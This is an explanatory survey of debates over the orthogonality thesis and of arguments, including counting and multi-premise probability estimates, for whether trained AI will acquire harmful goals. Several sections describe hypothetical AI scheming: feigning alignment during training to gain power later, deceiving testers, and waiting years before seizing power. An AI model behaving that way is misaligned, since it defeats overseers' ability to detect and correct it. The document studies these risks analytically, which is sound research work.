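Belrose had also called the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless", depending on what it meant. The forum essay *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* answers that the thesis wasn't trivial to the young Yudkowsky, though it may seem so to people who already accept it. The essay argues that the thesis is still useful for turning conversations toward what we want an AI to do and how it would come to have that goal.

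One critic replied that this is only of historical interest. The thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1, so it can't show whether the danger is great enough to justify drastic measures. The critic is right about that, but the thesis can still be used against someone who expects intelligence to produce good goals.

Another reader suggested that the thesis makes an important point when you add a second claim, that most arbitrarily chosen goals are bad. Together, the two claims give a reason not to build a superintelligence with random goals and expect it to become good as it gets smarter. The reader compared this to natural selection. "What survives, survives" is trivial on its own but becomes important when you add mutation, and nobody accuses biologists of a motte-and-bailey for adding it. The comparison is good as long as people state and defend the added claim.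 Biologists have plenty of evidence that mutations happen, but the claim that most arbitrary goals are bad helps to predict real AIs only if something makes their goals arbitrary.

The thesis doesn't favor caution by itself. One reader noted that someone could take it as a reason to hurry, because if an AI can have any goal, we "just" need to build one whose goal is to improve the world.

Commenters on both Belrose's announcement and this essay also complained that people use the thesis to slip in the idea that an AI must have one fixed goal. If almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, there could also be highly intelligent agents whose goals drift at random, agents whose goals people can correct from outside, and intelligent systems with no goals at all. This matters to the argument that developers have to get an AI's goal right the first time, because they might have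 longer to fix a mistake if the goal could still change.

### The 2026 dispute

The argument resumed on the forum LessWrong in spring 2026, after the publication of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Its author, who thinks competition would favor AIs that pursue intelligence itself, accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, which people use the paperclip maximizer to illustrate. The author complains that people also use the example to suggest, without arguing for it, that such a simple goal would survive while the machine became vastly more intelligent and reflected on what it wanted. Arguments for doom usually need this second claim, the author says, because they are about the systems people will actually build.

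Several readers didn't recognize the view under attack. One said that even Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. This reader called it "trivially false" that every goal is equally likely to emerge when people grow minds in a competitive environment, and said the thesis was never supposed to mean that. The reader also wasn't sure that the strong form was true. The goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime is easy to describe, but a machine with that goal might be much harder to build than the short description suggests.

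Another reader, who claimed to be fairly orthodox by the forum's standards, objected to the essay's statement that "orthogonalist circles" assume an AI can keep its goal without difficulty. The reader asked who assumed this, since the usual case that alignment is hard relies heavily on the difficulty of keeping a goal stable while an AI learns and modifies itself. The essay's author replied that if nobody had ever claimed that a superintelligence might well go on pursuing a worthless goal, the forum's wiki should record that nobody had.

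But the reader did believe there was a significant risk of this. That belief wasn't a return to the strong claim, because the reader said that the case for misalignment involves "a stack of additional arguments" and asked the author to keep that case separate from the thesis.

On the other side, one participant said that people often answer "but orthogonality thesis!" when someone suggests that an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal instead of something like paperclips. The participant had no specific example to hand. The person they were talking to found the story plausible, and suggested collecting real examples and calling the stronger claim "empirical orthogonality" to avoid confusion. The essay introduces that name, but the target named in its title is "strong orthogonality", which many readers of Yudkowsky would take to mean something else.

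The essay's author offered two weak pieces of evidence that the misreading is common. One was the 2022 poll of 16 people, although the second poll that year pointed the other way. The other was a forum article, but it correctly describes the thesis as an existence claim, that each level of intelligence is "compatible with" each objective.

The author also moved between the two claims. The essay opens by rejecting the idea that we should *expect* a superintelligence to keep a simple goal it picked up in training, but a note added at the top says the target is any version that would *allow* for a superintelligence without anything of value. One reader asked which the author meant, "should be expected" or "can". The author had set out to separate these claims and presumably wasn't trying to trick anyone, so other people who mix them up may not be trying to either.

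Both sides could be right about their main point. The thesis doesn't concern likely goals, but people may still cite it in conversation as if it did. "But orthogonality thesis!" is a good answer to someone who thinks a superintelligence *must* have a worthwhile goal, but not to someone who thinks it *probably* would. In a quick exchange, it may not be clear which claim the other person is making.

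### A test for particular texts

A text commits the error only if its claim about what AIs will probably want has no support besides the thesis. A reader can check this by setting aside every appeal to the thesis and seeing whether any support for the claim remains. That support should include a bridging premise, which is a further claim that connects the goals AIs could have to the goals they will probably have.

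| Text | Claim about likelihood | Support besides the thesis | Does it commit the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, chapter 8 | The first superintelligence may have a random or very simple goal | Simple goals are easier to build | No, though the premise may be false |
| Denkenberger and colleagues' introduction | An AI's goals "are essentially arbitrary" | None in that sentence | Yes, though their results don't depend on it |
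| Miles's comment about hitting a target | We should expect to miss | Good goals are a tiny part of the space, and building an AI is like sampling from it | No, though the sampling premise needs an argument |
| "But orthogonality thesis!" in reply to "it would *probably* have a good goal" | A good goal is not likely | None | Yes |
| The same words in reply to "it *must* have a good goal" | None | None needed | No |

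The test is lenient, since a text can pass with a bad bridging premise, but it shows what a critic should attack. A critic can answer a text that fails by pointing out the gap in its logic, but has to answer one that passes by arguing about simplicity, sampling or training. Authors often defend a premise elsewhere in a book or paper, so a critic should check the rest of it before deciding that a sentence has no other support.

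A motte-and-bailey requires more than failing the test. The same person also has to retreat to the weak claim under pressure and then return to the strong one. On a large forum, some people may predict disaster while others defend only the thesis. A skeptic who argues with both groups could easily feel that the other side keeps changing its story, even if no individual has.

### A change in the meaning of "intelligence"

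Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the argument for AI risk of a different switch. The argument has two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first is true of general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider whether it is worth doing, and the second only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. A machine that robs a bank to bribe its opponent at the board game Go is already considering things outside the game, so they find it arbitrary to assume that it would never consider whether some things matter more than Go. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental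 intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine could consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking one. But if "better" means "wins more games of Go", the answer is no when both choices lead to the same number of wins, and greater intelligence would make the machine less likely to get this wrong. Like Dung, he adds that the machine would judge any new goal by its current one. Häggström admits that his reply fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to act on, which he doubts. Otherwise his reply works, because it gives "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. It doesn't show how large the risk is. His own estimate is somewhere around 10 percent over the next hundred years, and he refers readers to a book for his much longer case.

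## The premises needed to predict an AI's goals

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom treats predicting what a superintelligence will want as a separate task from defending the orthogonality thesis. In the section on prediction, he says that the thesis allows for goals as bizarre as counting grains of sand, but that people may still be able to work out what a particular agent will do. He also says, loosely, that the thesis implies "the independence of intelligence and final goals". Read literally, that is the independence claim, which doesn't follow from his definition, but none of the prediction methods he suggests depends on it.

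### Bostrom's three routes

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives:

- **Design competence.** If the designers can give a machine a goal that it stably pursues, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. Someone who knows who will build the machine, and what they want from it, can make this prediction before the machine exists.
- **Inheritance.** A digital mind copied closely from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, and might keep some of them after upgrades make it superintelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or the upgrades could easily corrupt them.
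- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Instrumental convergence lets people guess some of what a machine will seek without knowing its final goal. Bostrom thinks this works better for more intelligent machines, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

Design competence and inheritance support predictions about an AI's final goals. Instrumental reasoning predicts only means, since a machine might seek more computing power whether its final goal is to cure diseases or to make paperclips.

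The design route also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they choose, which is a large assumption. In the footnote about what is practically easy, Bostrom says that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence. So a developer might struggle to build either a pure paperclip maximizer or a kind machine.

Today's large language models don't fit neatly into any of the three routes. Developers choose what to reward, but they don't write the goal into the model. They don't copy a brain either, although training on human writing might pass on some human motives less directly.

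### Finished agents and the process of building them

The orthogonality thesis is about finished agents. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question-and-answer session, Ben Garfinkel distinguishes it from a claim about how people build agents, which he calls the process orthogonality thesis. This second thesis holds that the process of giving a system capabilities is orthogonal to the process of giving it goals.

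Garfinkel thinks we usually can't cleanly separate changes that affect what a system can do from changes that affect what it is trying to do. A single change commonly affects both, whether a programmer edits code, a learning algorithm adjusts an AI's behavior, or a mutation alters a gene. Evolution, for example, didn't produce separate sets of genes for human abilities and human goals.

His example of a partial exception is the chess computer Deep Blue. Putting a minus sign in the right place in its code might make it play to lose, though it would probably be worse at losing than it had been at winning. The existence claim still holds, because a capable program could have either goal. But Deep Blue's method of judging positions was part of both its skill and its goal, and the programmers had built it for winning.

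One participant objected that most of the progress behind Deep Blue came from general advances in computing, and that DeepMind's learning methods had worked on many different Atari games. Garfinkel accepted that better hardware and basic research can serve almost any goal, but replied that whenever developers train a new agent, its goals and abilities still develop together.

The idea that intelligence and goals are separate may come partly from the mathematics used to model agents. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen points out that classical decision theory uses one set of variables for what an agent knows and another for what it values. He considers this separation convenient for modeling but unrealistic in practice.

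Garfinkel's distinction affects what kind of failure to expect. If developers added goals separately, they might finish a highly capable planner before discovering that they didn't know how to give it a good goal. If goals and abilities develop together, a failure to convey the goal will often show up as a lack of skill. For example, a company that can't tell good translations from bad ones will probably end up with a poor translator rather than an excellent one with strange goals.

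That is only partly reassuring, because a system can learn a real skill and a slightly wrong goal at the same time. A translation system rewarded for satisfying customers might become very good at satisfying people who can't read the original. Garfinkel doesn't reject the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence as usually stated. He thinks they fall far short of showing that the risk is high, although many presentations of AI risk have treated them as nearly enough.

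### From possible goals to harmful ones

Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, gives an example of a goal that is possible but unlikely. A species could strive for its own extinction, but natural selection would be unlikely to produce one, so we shouldn't expect to find it. Marks thinks AI threatens human existence, but supports that view with separate arguments about training and instrumental goals.

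To get from the thesis to the conclusion that advanced AI will probably have harmful goals, someone needs roughly six bridging premises:

1. The system has stable goals.
2. The building process does not reliably produce the goals that its developers intend.
3. The errors are large enough to matter.
4. Developers do not catch and fix the errors before deployment.
5. The errors survive further learning.
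6. Pursuing the mistaken goals with great capability does serious harm.

### Goals and errors

Whether an advanced AI has stable goals depends on what people choose to build. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He expects people to have strong incentives to build them, because planning helps with so many tasks. But he gives a 20 percent chance that the incentives will be weak, since a collection of specialized tools might do the same work without a planning system to direct them.

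The premise could also fail if an AI's aims changed with every conversation. Garfinkel thinks talk of goals is just a useful, loose way to summarize behavior, and he doubts that his cat has a definite utility function. If AIs are like cats in this respect, it may be a mistake to imagine them pursuing one goal forever. The thesis can't settle this because it assumes an agent with a final goal.

The premise that building is unreliable is almost certainly true in the strict sense that some gap between what developers intend and what they get is unavoidable, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they train the AI on a stand-in. The AI then fails to match even the stand-in perfectly, because its design can't represent the ideal solution, the training data are limited, and training doesn't find the best settings.

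The argument that training won't give an AI exactly the intended goal is convincing, but it doesn't show that the error will be large enough to matter. A thermostat doesn't keep a room at exactly 20 degrees either, and small deviations are rarely a problem. The orthogonality thesis adds that a badly wrong goal is possible and that intelligence alone won't guarantee a correction, but it doesn't show how often training produces such a goal.

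The size of the errors therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an AI chooses among a thousand plans worth between 0 and 10 points, at least one of which is worth 10. The AI can't see the true values, so it picks the plan that scores highest on a measure that is never off by more than one point. That plan will be worth at least 8. But if the measure overrates a single worthless plan by 100 points, the AI will choose that plan. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone tries hard to maximize it.

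*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that rare, huge errors are likely in general-purpose AI, because a stand-in goal leaves so much about the world unspecified. It also argues that nobody can know in advance how the errors are distributed, because nobody can express the true goal formally. Not knowing the distribution is a good reason for caution, but it is also a reason not to be confident that the rare errors will be huge.

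*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related argument that better planning tends to amplify a small misalignment. A weak AI with a slightly wrong goal may never find a plan that scores better on that goal than it should, but a strong one might. If that is right, the same error could be harmless in today's systems and disastrous in later ones. The orthogonality thesis doesn't help predict how large the error will be, since it allows errors of any size.

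### Testing, correction and harm

Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless the AI deceives its testers. He considers successful deception a fairly specific behavior, because the AI has to care about its own deployment, have enough to gain from it, and fool people who are probably looking for deception.

But a company that finds a problem with a system might still release it because the system is very profitable, because a rival is about to release its own, or because the managers overestimate their ability to control it.

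Companies can also add more safeguards, but how much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same situations. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes to find out how much their failures overlap. Suppose three tests each miss a tenth of dangerous systems. If their failures are independent, one dangerous system in a thousand will pass all three, but if they all miss the same systems, one in ten will. The orthogonality thesis allows for a dangerous AI clever enough to pass every test, but it has no bearing on how common such AIs would be.

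An error might also disappear as the AI goes on learning. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals, but he lists several exceptions:

- It might make promise-keeping a final goal so that others will trust it.
- It might change its goals because other people care what they are.
- It might already want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.
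- It might delete part of its goals to save memory, if that part would almost never affect its decisions.

The agent chooses all of these changes. Developers can also retrain an AI without its consent, so a bad goal may have to survive their attempts to remove it.

Carlsmith thinks that early accidents would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. He says this could fail if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from their mistakes, or if an AI with long-term goals behaves well for years after its release because seizing power isn't yet worth the risk. The thesis covers which goals an agent could have, but not how long the agent would keep them.

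The orthogonality thesis supports the last premise, about serious harm, more than it supports the others. Tarsney lists the thesis as one of two further premises needed to argue from instrumentally convergent power-seeking to catastrophe, partly because it removes any guarantee that a capable AI would be averse to power.

Even so, serious harm need not be permanent. If AIs' power-seeking had already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, Carlsmith gives only a 40 percent chance that it would grow until nearly everyone was permanently disempowered.

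He also considers the hope that AIs would end up with good goals on their own, so that losing power to them wouldn't be so bad. He notes that this outcome is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, a point he credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. But he doesn't expect AIs to converge on good goals just because those goals are objectively right.

### Multiplying the premises

Someone who has estimated how likely each premise is can multiply the estimates to get the probability that all six are true:

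P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the premises before it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes of a similar calculation, the multiplication rule doesn't require the events to be independent. People go wrong when they estimate each premise's probability separately and then multiply.

As an illustration, suppose that controlling what an AI learns is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each of the four premises about errors has a 90 percent chance of being true if control is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy, so each has a 50 percent chance overall. Suppose also that there is an 80 percent chance of stable goals and a 50 percent chance of serious harm, whether control is hard or easy.

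| Premise | Taken separately | Given the premises above |
|---|---|---|
| The system has stable goals | 80% | 80% |
| Building does not reliably produce the intended goals | 50% | 50% |
| Any errors would be large | 50% | 82% |
| Developers would not catch and fix them | 50% | 89% |
| They would survive further learning | 50% | 90% |
| Serious harm would follow | 50% | 50% |
| **Product** | **2.5%** | **13%** |

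The correct probability is 13 percent, about five times the product of the separate estimates. If building turns out to be unreliable, the chance that control is hard rises from 50 to 90 percent. The chance that any errors would be large then becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82 percent.

It is difficult to update this much on something you have only imagined. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from politics. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at most a 50 percent chance of passing each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2 percent. By late March, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75 percent.

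A low estimate might still have been reasonable in August. Silver's more likely mistake was failing to realize how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to pass four stages. Arbital adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so you can make almost anything seem unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

Carlsmith knew about these problems when he estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave a 65 percent chance that the relevant kind of AI would become feasible, an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build it, and a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but tempting ones. He then gave a 65 percent chance that some of these systems would seek power in very damaging ways, a 40 percent chance that this would permanently disempower humanity, and a 95 percent chance that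 the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 5 percent. A year later, he had raised his estimate to over 10 percent.

As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check because he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

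### More than one route to harm

Multiplying the probabilities of these premises also covers only one route to a dangerous AI. Someone could deliberately give an AI a harmful goal, which would make it dangerous without any error in training. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound for this reason. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all his premises.

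The remedy is to add the other routes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for a world in which someone builds transformative AI, with probability *p*₁, and AI then takes over, with probability *p*₂. There are two paths from there to extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

The factor (1 − *p*₃) prevents double counting, because the second path matters only if the first doesn't happen. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₄ are each 0.5 and *p*₃ is 0.4, the first path contributes 10 percent and the second 7.5 percent. Leaving out the second path would lower the estimate from 17.5 percent to 10 percent.

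*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar correction for gradual disempowerment, in which people permanently lose control without any single catastrophe. A forecaster who leaves out this possibility assumes that its probability is zero.

The forum essay *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that adding routes can mislead too. Suppose you list twenty unrelated routes to disaster and give each a 3 percent chance, because a smaller number would feel overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is then 46 percent. If the right figure for each is 0.3 percent, the correct total is about 6 percent.

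### Optimistic forecasts with the same structure

The same arithmetic can support the expectation that AI will have good goals. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that developers intend something benign, a 95 percent chance that training then produces roughly what they intend, and a 95 percent chance that the result survives further learning. Multiplying these gives an 86 percent chance of a benign AI. This calculation puts numbers on Bostrom's design route and is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

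A more detailed example comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and estimated a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. The estimate gives humanity five chances to escape:

- People might never build superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training might make them safe enough (70 percent).
- If it doesn't, better alignment methods might (70 percent).
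- If those fail too, people might notice a near miss and shut the AIs down (60 percent).
- Even then, the AIs might be unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. The blogger still considers that an insane risk.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had said that each estimate was conditional on the earlier escapes failing, but Harms answered that saying so isn't enough if you then choose each number from a general sense that the step is uncertain. He also thought the list left out other routes, including gradual disempowerment and deliberate misuse of AI, although Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of 8 percent.

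Harms imagined dividing the next century into years to show how easily the method can support the opposite conclusion. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each year, given that it survived the years before, it has only a 37 percent chance of surviving all hundred. The chance of doom is then 63 percent, even though 99 percent sounds generous for any one year.

The two calculations disagree so sharply partly because they multiply different things. Bentham's Bulldog treats the safeguards as backups, so disaster requires all of them to fail. Harms multiplies across years, and a failure in any one year is enough for disaster. Real safeguards could work either way. Testing is a backup for training if developers can throw away a bad system and start again. But Harms also suggests that one power-hungry AI might be able to hold humanity hostage even if the vast majority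 were aligned, in which case every powerful AI would have to be safe.

Correlation between AIs' failures can raise the chance that all of them are safe. If a hundred AIs each have a 99 percent chance of being safe and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all of them are safe is only 37 percent. If they are copies of one system that are either all safe or all dangerous, the chance is 99 percent.

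## Arguments from the number and simplicity of possible goals

Some people argue, without working through a chain of premises, that a trained AI will probably end up with a harmful goal because harmful goals vastly outnumber good ones. Robert Miles uses this reasoning when he asks why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a current version of this argument on an If Anyone Builds It web page about why an AI might not pursue what its training aimed for. An AI trained to paint your barn red might come to care about red barns, but it might instead come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks from you, or seeing bright colors. Any of these preferences could lead it to paint the barn. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would most likely have a mixture of them, which could lead to very different behavior if it became much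 more intelligent.

### The weighting behind the count

As a formal inference, the argument goes like this:

1. Of the *N* goals that would lead an AI to do well in training, only *k* are good, and *k* is tiny compared with *N*.
2. Training is equally likely to produce any of the *N* goals.
3. So the probability of a good goal is *k*/*N*, which is tiny.

People often leave out the second step, but the conclusion needs it or something close to it.

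Suppose that 1,000 goals are possible, 10 of them good and 990 harmful. If all are equally likely, the chance of a good goal is 1 percent. But a training process could make each good goal 9 percent likely and each harmful one about 0.01 percent likely. The chance of a good goal would then be 90 percent, although harmful goals would still outnumber good ones by 99 to 1.

| How many times as likely each good goal is as each harmful one | Chance of a good goal |
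|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 891 | 90% |
| 9,801 | 99% |

The count has some use, because it shows how strongly training has to favor good goals. But adding harmful goals to the list doesn't change the chance of a good goal unless training might produce the new ones. If someone thought of another million harmful goals that this process would never produce, the chance of a good goal would still be 90 percent.

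### Counting the same goals differently

An even weighting can also give different probabilities for the same AI, depending on what you count as one goal. Suppose each of the 990 harmful goals is to make as many as possible of some object, such as paperclips or thimbles. If you count these as one goal, "maximize the number of some object," the list has 11 goals, 10 of them good, and an even weighting makes a good goal 91 percent likely. If you list only "good" and "harmful," a good goal is 50 percent likely.

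The forum essay *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this problem to Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable answers:

- If you pick the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
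- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If you pick the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

The question has no definite answer until you say how you choose the chord. In the same way, the chance that a "random" AI has a good goal depends on how you choose the AI.

One reader accepted that there is no uniquely correct way to describe all possible goals, but argued that friendly goals will be a tiny share under almost any description that doesn't build in a lot of very specific information. The essay's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and replied with a biological example. Of all possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would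 produce blobs of brain. Yet it isn't that hard for a selection process to favor legs. The author thinks we don't know how hard it is to create a selection process that favors not killing us.

The two are closer than they sound. The reader illustrated the case for counting with made-up numbers. A superintelligent neural network chosen at random would have almost no chance of being friendly, but the chance might be about 20 percent if developers first trained it on existing data, and perhaps 50 percent after further training. As the reader acknowledged, nearly all of the final estimate comes from beliefs about training. Training on human writing adds the kind of specific information the reader thought friendly goals would need.

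### Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting

The best-known criticism of this reasoning is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published on their AI Optimists blog. They mainly targeted an argument by Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power and pursue its own later. The argument is that a very wide range of long-term goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

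Belrose and Pope point out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn anything general. A network *overfits* if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. There are far more ways to get new examples wrong than to get them right, so if we just counted the possibilities, we would expect almost every network to overfit.

They illustrate this with a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, ways to assign a sum to every pair. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right, and the share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Even so, the network learned to solve problems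 it hadn't seen.

Networks are nonetheless able to overfit badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. In one experiment, ordinary training avoided many such solutions and reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples.

The comparison is a strong objection to treating every possible behavior as equally likely, but much weaker support for Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Researchers can detect overfitting because the network gives wrong answers on new problems, whereas a capable schemer would give the right answers in both training and testing. Steven Byrnes similarly says in a comment on the essay that almost any goal is compatible with good performance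 in training if the AI understands that behaving well now will help it get what it wants later.

Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a separate goal whose possible contents we could count. They think it learns many habits that suit particular situations, and that when we talk about its goals we are just summarizing its behavior. But they admit that this leaves open which habits will have the most influence in unfamiliar situations, which is also the worry about the barn painter.

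Carlsmith replied that a large number of options of one kind can be a reason to take that kind seriously, even if you don't treat every option as equally likely. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and only about 100 others, it's reasonable to consider that Bob went to a Chinese one, even if he didn't choose at random. This is fair if you know nothing about Bob's tastes, but the number of Chinese restaurants matters much less if you know that he usually orders pizza.

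### Hubinger's reply

In his comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting every possible pattern of answers gives absurd results. He argued for counting programs instead, giving simpler ones more weight.

Suppose a computer reads its program from an endless string of random 0s and 1s. If the rule for addition takes 10 bits to write, one string in 2^10, or 1,024, begins with that rule, whatever follows it. If memorizing the training problems takes 20 bits, followed by many more bits that fix the answers to new problems, only one string in 2^20, about a million, begins with the memorizing program. There may be a huge number of ways to fill in the remaining answers, but together they share that one-in-a-million chance. Addition is therefore 1,024 times as likely as memorization, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will generalize.

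Hubinger then applied the same method to deception. His argument uses letters, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify a good goal, 15 bits to specify that an AI has some long-term goal that would lead it to deceive us, and 10 more bits to specify which one. Each deceptive goal then takes 25 bits, so it is 1/32 as likely as the good goal. But there are 2^10, or 1,024, deceptive goals, so together they are 32 times as likely as the good one. If those were the only options, the chance of deception would be 32/33, or about 97 percent.

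The result depends on how complex the good goal is. If it took only 12 bits, it would be eight times as likely as all the deceptive goals combined. Hubinger accepts that people could dispute his assumption about its complexity, though he thinks a good goal is probably even more complex than a complete deceptive one. He also assumes that the two kinds of AI need equally complex knowledge and planning abilities, and that these are separate from the goal. He says this isn't very realistic.

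Belrose objected that Hubinger's weighting isn't neutral, because it makes short programs exponentially more likely than long ones. Hubinger answered that the weighting treats every bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the preference for short programs follows from that. Belrose also saw no reason to expect conclusions about programs on an endless string to apply to neural networks. She conceded that this weighting might well favor scheming, but took that as a reason not to use it as a model of real training. It is essentially the weighting used in AIXI, which nobody can build.

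Part of the trouble is that people use "simple" in different senses. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it. Carlsmith complains that discussions of the subject are often vague about what simplicity means and how training is supposed to select for it. Belrose said in another comment that she had a different kind of simplicity in mind and was still researching which functions networks favor.

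Hubinger is right that the overfitting example doesn't refute every possible count. But in his version, the conclusion depends mostly on the weighting. Another commenter asked what counting adds once you weight by simplicity, and gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but you can still be confident that it comes up heads about 60 percent of the time.

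### What neural networks favor

Researchers have since measured some of the weighting in real networks. A network's behavior depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and many settings of these weights can produce nearly the same behavior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the size of the region around a trained network's weights where behavior stays similar. The region was smaller for networks that had overfit, so randomly chosen weights would be less likely to fall in it. This fits the idea that networks generalize mainly because simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights.

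Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested that idea on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits or clothing. Every weight was either +1 or −1, so a network with 75,958 weights had 2^75,958 possible settings. They estimated how accurate a network would typically be on new images if you chose its weights at random from all the settings that classify every training image correctly. They compared this with the accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way, using 30, 300 or 600 training images. The advantage of ordinary training generally shrank as the number of images increased.

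So counting can help predict what a network will learn, as long as we count settings of the weights instead of possible behaviors. But these experiments measured accuracy on images. To make a similar count for an AI's goals, we would need a reliable way to tell which goal each setting produces. We also can't infer much about whether a good goal is simpler than a harmful one from the simplest way to recognize a digit.

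### Whether simple goals are easier to build

Bostrom claims that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values. One of his examples of a simple goal is counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. His claim doesn't rely on weighting all possible goals equally. If he is right, the weighting favors goals most people would consider worthless.

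Training on human writing makes the claim less plausible for language models. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay argued that a goal's simplicity should be measured relative to the AI's own picture of the world. Defining "what my developers would approve of" from scratch might take an enormous program. A model that has already learned about developers and approval might need only a short pointer to them, much as you can refer to a long poem by its title.

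This helps harmful goals too. The same reader saw no reason for something close to "get a high reward" to be any less simple for such a model. Learning from human text may remove much of the disadvantage that Bostrom expected human-like values to have, but it doesn't follow that models will be more likely to acquire those values than other goals.

A simple goal also has to survive training. An AI that cared only about counting sand, and didn't realize it was being trained, would have no reason to answer users' questions well, so it would earn little reward and training would change it. It could do well if it understood that it was being trained and answered the questions so that it could count sand later, but then it would be a schemer. For language models, Bostrom's example therefore seems to need a reason to expect scheming as well as an argument from simplicity.

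AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several kinds of goal that an AI might develop, including the ones its developers intended and stand-ins that would earn a high reward. The vast majority of possible goals fall into a leftover category called "other", but it is hard to explain plausibly why an AI would develop most of the specific goals in that category, such as counting sand on Boracay.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats counting and simplicity as only part of a forecast. The essay suggests estimating how likely each motivation is, leaving reward aside, and then adjusting for how well it does in training, roughly as you would update a belief on new evidence. The number of possible long-term goals favors schemers over AIs that simply want reward. Speed favors the reward-seekers, because they can skip working out why reward would help with some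 other goal. The motivations that developers intend might also start with a high probability, because they are prominent in human writing and in the developers' own guidelines.

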